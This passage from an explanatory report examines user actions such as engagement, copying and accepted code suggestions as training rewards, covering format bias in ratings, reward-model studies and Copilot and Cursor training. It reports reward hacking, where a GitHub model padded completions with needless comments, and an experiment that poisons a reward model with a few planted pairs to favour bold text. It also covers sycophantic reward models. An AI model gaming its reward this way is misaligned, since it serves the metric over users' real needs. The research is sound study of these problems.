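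| Whether the reader wants such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wants such posts, politics only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. But for politics, the algorithm chose posts that they wanted less. An average over all topics can hide a category in which engagement is misleading, and a reward based on whether users copy a response could have the same problem with warnings or medical questions.

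The researchers also simulated a different ranking by keeping the ten posts each reader most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This list contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's. But most of the reduction came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and posts hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's stated wishes have biases too, and an assistant trained on them might tell users what they want to hear.

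The participants were younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats. The study captured their feeds at a single moment and measured reactions to individual posts, so it can't show that the algorithm changed anyone's politics over time. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that ranking had no significant effect on polarisation over periods of up to three months.

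A newer study suggests that some actions are much better evidence than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as tradition, caring and independence. They used a language model to identify the values posts expressed, then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones.

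People's values correlated moderately (0.30) with those in posts from the accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with those the algorithm promoted. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though a repeat of the study found a slightly positive figure for Republicans.

The researchers attribute the mismatch partly to replies. People tended to like and repost posts that fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats, perhaps because people reply to argue. X reportedly weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) says the study found that people engage more with posts they disagree with, but the data on likes and reposts don't support that broad claim. The evidence about actions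 is also limited, with 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and the researchers say that testing the proposed cause requires an experiment.

Copying is probably more like reposting than replying, because people usually copy something to use it. If so, a reward for copying would avoid one of the worst problems with engagement on X. It could still give too much weight to one action because that action is easy to count.

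### When people do what they don't want

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people want when their preferences are inconsistent. Economists often trust behaviour over what people say, because talk commits people to nothing. The paper's model gives each user an impulsive side, which reaches for the next item, and a reflective side, which cares whether the time was well spent. A platform records only the combined behaviour, so even if its operators want users to be happy, it can make them worse off by giving them more of what they consume.

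As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that every clip in two feeds lasts a minute. On reflection, a user values a clip from feed A as much as three minutes of other leisure, and a clip from feed B as much as half a minute. The user watches four clips from A, feels satisfied and leaves. After each clip from B, the user has a 90% chance of impulsively watching another, so they watch ten on average.

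Feed B gets more engagement, with ten clips watched compared with four on feed A. But A leaves the user better off by the equivalent of eight minutes, and B leaves them worse off by five. More data on viewing time would only make the platform more certain that people watch more of B. To discover that A is better for them, it needs some other evidence about what users value.

An experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* supports the distinction. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted at the time with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but afterwards they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

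The last result suggests one way to detect the problem. The 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues describes a proposal to use people's later return to a platform as evidence of what they prefer on reflection, since returning is less impulsive than watching the next clip. This evidence is far from perfect, because people can also return out of habit.

The argument also applies to copying, but only for some users. A student who wants to learn programming may copy a finished solution and later wish the assistant had given a hint instead. If the code was correct and the student was satisfied when copying it, neither testing the code nor correcting for action propensity would reveal the problem. An office worker who needs the same code for a report has no such conflict, and a hint would waste their time.

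### Ranking by surveys and other signals

Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that experiments consistently find much higher long-term retention with engagement-ranked feeds than with chronological ones. This is the practical case for engagement, and a serious argument against treating it as mere compulsion. However, a chronological feed is a weak comparison because it doesn't select posts by what a person would like.

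Other signals may improve an engagement-based feed. At a workshop cited by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict users' answers to survey questions about individual posts, and that ranking by those predictions can improve retention. However, the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that using surveys in recommendations was far from widespread. Few users answer surveys, so platforms have much less data on opinions than on clicks.

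To get around this shortage, Meta surveys a random sample of viewers every day, asking them to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests (*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, 2026). It weights the replies to correct for who gets the survey and who answers it. It then trains a small model on the weighted replies, which works alongside the much larger model that ranks videos. This way, a few answers can influence the ranking for people who never saw the survey.

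Other experiments have changed the ranking without asking about each post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ranked feeds by the values that users said they held. In studies of 141 and 250 people, these feeds differed from feeds ranked by engagement. That difference doesn't show that people are better off with either kind of feed.

Northwestern University (2026) reported a two-month field experiment with about 20 million posts. It compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that demoted constant posters and posts likely to be toxic, to reduce the influence of extreme users. The third feed cut exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. An experiment on Twitter, which Milli and colleagues cite, likewise found that demoting hostile posts didn't reduce liking and sharing.

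These results suggest that a company can correct some faults of engagement signals without losing its users. They are less informative about accuracy, because viewers know whether a video interested them, but a user may give five stars to a database command without realizing it is wrong.

### How far the comparison with assistants holds

A recommender chooses among existing items, so one trained on clicks can't promote videos with misleading thumbnails if there are none. Creators do learn what the algorithm promotes, and Milli and colleagues warn that this may make its long-term effects larger than those they measured, but this depends on people noticing and changing their work.

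A language model can itself produce the feature that gets rewarded. If users copy answers more often when they contain code blocks, training on that signal can make the model add code blocks to answers on any subject, including questions that no human expert would have answered with code. Researchers have already trained language models to write text that wins clicks. The record of search engines and social media probably understates this risk.

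Assistant developers can also collect evidence about whether a response worked that social media companies lack. Someone scrolling through a feed has usually asked for nothing in particular, so no post can be a wrong answer. But a person who asks an assistant for a script finds out whether it runs. If it fails, they may complain, ask again or switch to another product, and the developer can connect those events to the original answer.

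The outcome of using an answer corrects the reward only if it arrives in time and the developer records it. A faulty script can crash within seconds, but a nightly backup to the same disk as the original files appears to work until the disk fails. Many wrong answers never produce a visible failure, such as a false date in a school essay or a summary that leaves out the most important objection. Users who receive such answers are in much the same position as searchers who trusted the first result.

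## Preference for lists, bold text and length in rating data

The best evidence on whether people and reward models favour certain formats comes from ratings in which someone compares two answers and picks one. Researchers have used these ratings to look for *format bias*, a preference for features such as lists, bold text, emojis or length even when the content is no better.

Some studies look for features that winning answers share across thousands of votes. Others use *matched pairs*, two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature.

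### Features of winning answers

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked for seven features in 49,865 Chatbot Arena comparisons and about 170,000 from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges other models' answers against its own.

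| Feature | Arena visitors: winners | Arena visitors: losers | GPT-4: winners | GPT-4: losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative tone ("Sure, ...") | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |

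Winning answers had more of every feature measured, and the gap in bold text was far larger when GPT-4 judged than when people did. Emojis and links were rare, and winning answers had slightly more of them even in the human ratings, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 favors these features and people don't.

These counts don't show that judges preferred the formatting itself. The models at the top of AlpacaEval's leaderboard use a lot of bold text and lists, so a judge who preferred the better models would produce a similar table. The two answers in a comparison can also differ in much more than format. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a preference for links with a user's request for sentences from reliable publications containing the phrase "There are great options". The preferred answer gave two quotations that look invented, credited to *The Guardian* and *Forbes*, while the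 rejected answer declined to quote.

### Controlling for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an attempt by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena to separate a model's style from its strength. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning the results of paired contests into scores. Each language model has a strength θ, and the probability that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths. Style control adds a term for each feature of the two answers:

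$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k=\text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, and f is the amount of feature k in an answer. The features in the first version were length in tokens (words or parts of words) and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Dividing by the sum measures the difference relative to the total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients γ together from all the votes.

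| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while a one-unit advantage in lists raises it only to 50.8%. Leaving length out of the regression more than triples the coefficient for lists, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. Part of the apparent preference for lists in the raw votes is therefore probably a preference for longer answers.

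Controlling for style changed the ranking considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for formatting alone would have put Claude 3 Opus 8th. Many models had similar scores, so a small adjustment could move one of them several places.

In effect, the regression tests whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual relative to its opponent's. This accounts for the model's general strength, but an individual answer may be longer because it contains more. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where explaining each step makes the answer both longer and better. The regression would attribute the improvement to length and so underrate the model.

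Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard, based on votes from people who were already using the company's chat application. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also favoured answers with more Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from 9th place to 5th when Scale AI controlled for Markdown alone.

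But the same regression found a preference for answers that took longer to load. Few people enjoy waiting, so a positive coefficient may not mean that users like the feature itself. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a delay with careful thought, or that something missing from the regression explains the pattern. The preference for longer answers could have similar explanations.

Arena still uses style control and has extended it. One version also controls for emojis and tone, after Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable in data up to July 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped applying style control by default to its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, it added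 corrections for two other biases in some of its votes, including an advantage for the answer on the left.

None of these adjustments checks whether an answer is true. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by votes.

### The same answer with and without a feature

Matched pairs mostly rule out differences in content as the explanation. Zhang and colleagues collected answers that contained a feature, deleted only that feature, and had GPT-4 and six other models judge 200 pairs for each of six features. A judge with no preference would choose the formatted version about half the time. The table shows how often five of the judges chose it, counting a tie as half a win.

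| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

Six of the seven judges favoured bold text, but the judges' preferences for other features varied. FsfairX gave lower scores to answers with emojis, which Zhang and colleagues link to its training data, where emojis were slightly more common in the rejected answers. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several known biases, had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

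The percentages show how often a judge chose the formatted version, but not by how much. Most of these reward models give each answer a numerical score, so bold text would win every comparison even if it added only a tiny amount to each score. GPT-4 could declare a tie, and did so for 53% of the list pairs. It chose the version without a list in only 2.5% of them. (Those figures imply an overall score of 71% for lists, slightly below the one in the table.)

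Formatting can outweigh a difference in content. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow and preferred the more rigorous one until the researchers added bold text to the other. They chose the example to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments directly with people's. It tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. For every question, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it. The two rewrites were compared with each other, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

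Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were paid online workers, except for vagueness, where the questions needed expert knowledge and three of the researchers judged the answers. The study recorded how often the reward models and the people chose the exaggerated version, and how often the two groups disagreed about a pair.

People disliked padding and chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while four reward models chose it 60.1% of the time on average. People chose the version with jargon 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. The reward models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, well above the human rate. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

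Lists were an exception. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The two disagreed only about 15% of the time, the lowest rate for any feature.

These results on length seem to contradict the Arena votes, where longer answers did better. A likely explanation is that longer answers usually contain more, and people value the extra material but dislike padding when it is the only difference. The conditions also differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues made participants write a reason for every choice, which probably encouraged careful reading, whereas an Arena visitor can skim two answers and vote.

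The matched pairs had flaws too. In the paper's example of vagueness, the two answers also differ in structure, since the vague one is a list of headings and the specific one is prose. The appendix prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error in the paper, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structured and unstructured versions may have differed in more than structure.

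### When a list deserves to win

Lists and headings can make an answer better. Someone following installation instructions on a phone can find the next step more easily in a numbered list than in a paragraph. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure bias by a model's disagreement with people, and by that standard the reward models had almost no excess preference for lists. Removing the preference entirely would give users answers that most of them like less.

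Matched pairs can't show whether people are right to prefer lists. Because the content is the same, the list can't have won by being more accurate, but people may have chosen it because it was easier to use or because it looked more thorough. To distinguish these, researchers would need to measure what readers could do afterwards, such as how quickly they found a fact or how many errors they noticed. These studies recorded only which answer people chose. Regressions on votes are even less informative because the content varies along with the format.

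In some cases the formatting has no plausible benefit. Zhang and colleagues describe a task where the model had to categorize a news headline. Both answers were "Arts & Culture", and the preferred one was in bold. A reward model also doesn't benefit from easier reading, so its preference for bold text reflects only which answers won in its training data.

There is also some evidence that raters give too much weight to visible features. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well training had worked. If users judge answers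 similarly when deciding what to copy, a wrong answer that looks complete could earn more reward than a short correct one.

### How a small preference spreads through training

Reward models learn these preferences from the comparisons in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the dataset behind the four reward models they tested. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Across the five features in the matched pairs, the average correlation between a feature's presence and the reward models' choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. The researchers suggest that reward models exaggerate small patterns in the data, though a correlation can't prove this.

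Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from a dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then repeated the training after adding a few pairs in which both answers had the same content and the label favoured the formatted one.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model chooses bold | Reward model chooses list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
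| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Each column shows the result of planting only that feature. The dataset had 71,600 comparisons before the researchers removed any, so 0.7% was at most about 500 pairs, which was enough to produce a strong preference.

The experiment made the format preference unusually easy to learn, however. The responses in each planted pair differed only in format, and no other comparison in the data contained that format, so nothing contradicted the preference. In ordinary data, the better-formatted answer sometimes loses. The result shows that a reward model can learn a format preference from very little evidence, but not that every small imbalance in a log of copies would have the same effect.

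The simplest way to use a reward model to choose the answers that users see is *best-of-n selection*, which doesn't change the language model. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Using a reward model trained on both kinds of planted pair, Zhang and colleagues found that as n increased, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

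These increases are modest. If the choice depended only on bold text and each answer had an independent 42.8% chance of containing it, choosing between just two answers would raise the share to 67%. The true ceiling is lower, because some prompts get bold text in nearly every answer and others in almost none. Still, other qualities probably had considerable weight in the reward model's scores.

Training can go further than selection, because it makes the model write more of the favoured answers in the first place. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without the reinforcement learning described earlier. In this experiment, the model wrote five answers to each prompt and the reward model identified the best, y_w, and the worst, y_l. Training then reduced the loss

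$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

by raising the probability of the best answer relative to the worst, compared with the reference model. The symbols have the same meanings as in the KL-penalised objective.

In *offline* DPO, the original model writes all the answers before training starts. In *iterative* DPO, training runs in rounds, each using answers from the newest version of the model. If the first round makes lists more common, more of the answers in the second round will contain lists, and training can reinforce them again. Zhang and colleagues used 60,000 prompts for both methods, splitting them into three rounds for iterative DPO. They also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that likewise scores the model's latest answers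 as it trains.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | School maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

After iterative DPO, more than a quarter of answers contained bold text, up from almost none. One round with 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with all 60,000. This is good evidence for the argument's third premise, that training against a biased reward model shifts the policy.

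The results don't support the fourth premise, that the shift makes responses less correct. The maths score rose with DPO and fell by about three points with PPO, while the programming score barely changed. But these tests have definite answers, and adding bold text to a correct solution doesn't make it wrong. A format that replaces a warning or an explanation could do more harm than one that only changes how an answer looks.

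Such a shift can also happen without planted data. The table of results includes two models that other groups had trained from the same starting point on their own preference data. One used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and the other in 7.9%, and about half of each model's answers contained lists. The language models in these experiments had only about eight billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. The makers of Meta's character chatbots monitor lists and emojis in the chatbots' responses because of this risk.

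### Removing the bias, and what remains

One remedy is to delete every comparison that contains the unwanted format. Zhang and colleagues had to discard 57% of their data to do this, and the reward model became worse at judging content. Its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

A reward model that produces two scores, one for formatting and one for quality, worked better. Training pushes the first score to account for formatting and penalises the second for correlating with the number of bold words or list items. The developer then uses only the quality score. This reduced the preference for bold text in matched pairs from 89% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy stayed close to the original. A result near 50% is ideal only if the format never helps, which is doubtful for lists.

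Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models not to favor features such as structure and jargon. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the label marking that answer as worse. Training on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature, with some ordinary comparisons added for structure and jargon, reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed.

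Almost all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by about 23 and 17 percentage points. For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models' preference for lists had already matched people's, so training them to score lists lower moved them away from human judgement. With only 100 questions, the increase could be due to chance, but it illustrates the danger of treating every format preference as a fault.

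Newer reward models have a different problem with length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested four recent reward models, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard, and an older one. For school maths questions, they prepared a wrong answer of about 180 words, a right answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the right answer averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model would choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether the right answer was wordy or not.

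The older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the right one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to eliminate the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

Other biases persisted in the newer models. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured agreement between 24% and 63% of the time. They penalised expressions of doubt, and the position of an answer in a list of options affected their scores. Each also tended to reward or penalise text that resembled the writing of particular language models. This effect was usually weak, with an average correlation of about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Fein and colleagues did not test lists or bold text, so their results don't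 show whether the strong preference for bold text in older reward models persists.

They also tried to remove each bias from inside the reward model. For length, they compared the model's internal activity on wordy and concise answers, found the average difference, and subtracted that component before the model calculated its score. The method worked fairly well for length and for expressions of doubt. It failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without affecting agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

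Correcting the length bias improved accuracy only slightly. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new maths questions, the average share of chosen answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. A bias can be easy to detect in matched pairs and still have little practical effect, at least when the answers come from a model that hasn't been trained to exploit it.

### Code blocks, and the difference between rating and copying

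There is little evidence about code blocks, the format that matters most for copying. Zhang and colleagues, Bharadwaj and colleagues, and Fein and colleagues didn't test them, and LMSYS left them out of its regression. Scale AI's count of Markdown elements may include code blocks, but the company reports no separate effect for them. Researchers could look for such an effect in the 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in 2025, since about a quarter of recent prompts concerned coding.

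Researchers could learn more by showing people the same draft email with and without a code block around it, and recording both ratings and copies. The two measures might differ because chat products often put a Copy button on code blocks, which could increase copying even if nobody thought the email looked better.

Formatting could also have opposite effects on ratings and copies. Bold headings may help an answer win a vote but are a nuisance to someone who wants to paste the text into a plain email. The rating studies therefore support only by analogy the first premise, that users act on some kinds of answer more than others. They are better evidence for the second and third, since a reward model can learn a pattern in its labels whether the labels come from votes or copies.

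In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, based on behavioural signals such as file downloads, retries and users' disapproval. One signal measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. By September, Arena had found that models that made more mistakes had more chances to score, while a model that was right the first time earned no credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge, including those where the user had nothing to correct.

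## Accepted code suggestions as a reward

Coding tools are the closest tested case of rewarding a model when people use what it writes. As a programmer types, a tool such as GitHub Copilot suggests code, which the programmer can insert by pressing Tab. The *acceptance rate* is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. It resembles a copy rate, but a rejected suggestion is better evidence of failure than a chat answer that nobody copies, because a suggestion's only purpose is to go into the file.

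Most of the evidence about training on real acceptances comes from companies reporting on their own products, and they publish few details. Academic methods usually don't need users. The code completion methods surveyed in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) take their rewards from existing code, for example by measuring how closely a suggestion resembles what the original programmer wrote.

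### Acceptance and the feeling of productivity

GitHub had a reason to trust accepted suggestions as a signal. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues emailed a survey in early 2022 to 17,420 users of a free Copilot preview and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage logs. They averaged each respondent's ratings of twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", into a productivity score.

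The researchers had thought that *persistence*, whether accepted code is still in the user's work some time later, might be a better measure. A wrong suggestion wastes the programmer's time both in reading it and in deleting it. For the average user, 64% of accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. When suggestions with small edits were also counted, the figures were 86% and 76%.

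| Measure | Correlation with the productivity score |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.24 |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.22 |
| Accepted and unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.17 |
| Characters accepted per hour | 0.16 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of accepted suggestions | 0.06 |
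| Unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of accepted suggestions | 0.00 |

Acceptance alone had the highest correlation with how productive programmers felt. Once they had accepted a suggestion, whether it stayed in the code had almost no connection with that feeling. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that a rough template to edit may help more than a perfect line that saves a few keystrokes.

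A correlation of 0.24 is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in the scores. The survey also compared people with each other, so its finding that people who accept more suggestions feel somewhat more productive doesn't establish that the suggestion most likely to be accepted is the best one to show.

In the study by Mozannar and colleagues described earlier, which timed programmers as they worked, the model with the higher acceptance rate was not the one that saved more time. Programmers who received suggestions as they typed accepted 5% of them from the larger version of CodeLlama and 9% from the smaller one, though this difference could be due to chance. Counting both suggestions and chat, people with the larger model took about 64 seconds less per task than people working alone, while those with the smaller one took about 10 seconds more.

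Consistent with the timings, accepted suggestions from the larger model were more likely to remain in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. However, programmers accepted fewer than 600 suggestions in the experiment. People who accept only one suggestion in twenty are also probably choosing carefully, which would raise persistence even if the model were no better.

### Why acceptance favours short suggestions

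Ziegler and colleagues warned against using acceptance as the only criterion. A company could cut each suggestion in half and show the halves one after the other, turning one acceptance into two with few extra rejections. The acceptance rate would rise with no benefit to the programmer.

A reward model could learn to favor short suggestions without anyone planning it. Suppose a tool can offer up to five lines of code, and each line has an independent 80% chance of being what the programmer wants. The first line alone is right 80% of the time, but all five are right only 33% of the time. A tool that offers whatever people are most likely to accept will therefore offer one line.

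In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with the logs of 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had accepted about a fifth of the 168,807 Copilot suggestions they saw. They trained a model to predict acceptance from the existing code and the suggestion. They then took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut off each solution at every possible point, and used the model to score all the truncated versions. Every version was a correct beginning, so the complete solution should have scored highest.

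When the model received only a description of the problem, the length of its top choice varied almost evenly from very short to complete. When it also received one to three lines of the solution, its top choice tended to be very short. For more than 60 problems, the top choice was in the shortest fifth of possible lengths, and for at least 40, it was a single token.

This is evidence that a reward model can learn from acceptances to prefer short code, but nobody trained a language model on its scores. The researchers also note that the prediction model learned only from suggestions that Copilot selected to show. If most of those were short, the bias toward short code could come partly from Copilot.

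Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), however, found no meaningful difference in length between accepted and rejected suggestions. Their paper, *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed logs of about 66,000 suggestions to 113 developers at a large technology company. But these suggestions appeared at different places in different programs, and a tool may offer long suggestions mainly where the next few lines are predictable, which could hide an effect of length. A reward model has to compare short and long suggestions for the same place, as in the experiment with truncated solutions.

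The largest differences Jiang and colleagues found were in who received the suggestions. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects that had accepted many before. Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing at the time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues used data from 21 programmers who had labelled what they were doing at each suggestion, such as thinking or looking at documentation. A model that predicted acceptance without these labels was right 62% of the time, and one that used them was right 84%.

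These influences are a form of action propensity. They allow a tool to raise its acceptance rate by choosing when to show suggestions, though they don't favour one suggestion over another at the same moment. The Microsoft study included a filter that did this by hiding suggestions with a low predicted chance of acceptance. In the test data, programmers had accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions. At one setting, the filter would have hidden 53 of every 100, including about five that programmers had accepted.

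That leaves about 18 acceptances out of 47 suggestions, or 38%. (The paper gives 45.6% but notes that this is probably too high.) The acceptance rate rises by more than two-thirds, while the number of accepted suggestions falls by a fifth. Programmers could still benefit, because they wouldn't have to read 48 suggestions they didn't want. The researchers write that only a user study could establish whether programmers become more productive.

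### Counting the characters that stay

In October 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reported that the company had originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for *accepted and retained characters*, the amount of text from accepted suggestions that stays in the user's code, but doesn't state how long the text must stay. A new custom model increased this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

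An early version of the model that GitHub trained with reinforcement learning had the opposite fault of writing completions that were too long and full of comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. GitHub called this reward hacking and began penalising unnecessary comments.

GitHub doesn't say which reward caused the padding. It describes training the model for quality, relevance and helpfulness, and mentions retained characters only as a general target and a measure in live tests. We therefore can't conclude that counting characters caused the padding. But a reward based on characters would encourage it, as these invented figures for one place in a program illustrate.

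| Suggestion | Length in characters | Chance of acceptance | Average characters retained, if users delete nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line of a function | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| Whole function | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Whole function with needless comments | 350 | 36% | 126 |

The single line scores highest on acceptance, and the padded function on retained characters. If the programmer needs the plain function, acceptance rewards too little code and retained characters reward too much.

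Checking what stays in the file corrects for padding only if people remove it. If everyone who accepted the padded function deleted its comments, its average would fall to 72 characters, and the plain function would score higher. But a needless comment doesn't stop a program from working, so many people will leave it in.

JetBrains, which makes code editors, also relies mainly on a measure of volume, which *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines as the share of symbols in newly written code that came from completions. This too could reward length. The company separately counts how often people actively cancel a suggestion, for example by pressing Escape, and considers this a better sign of frustration than continuing to type.

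### Learning when to suggest nothing

The company behind the code editor Cursor trains its completion model, Tab, directly on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company wanted it to interrupt people less. Copilot had used a separate filter to block low-scoring suggestions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they instead trained the model itself to learn when to withhold a suggestion.

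In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive when p is above 25%, so the model maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion above that threshold and making none below it. More generally, if the reward is a for an acceptance and −b for a rejection, a suggestion has positive expected reward when p is greater than b/(a+b). Cursor can therefore set the threshold by choosing a and b.

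The threshold determines only when to show a suggestion. Among the possible suggestions, the one most likely to be accepted has the highest average reward, p − 0.25, and it is often the shortest. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size, but the company hasn't published the formula.

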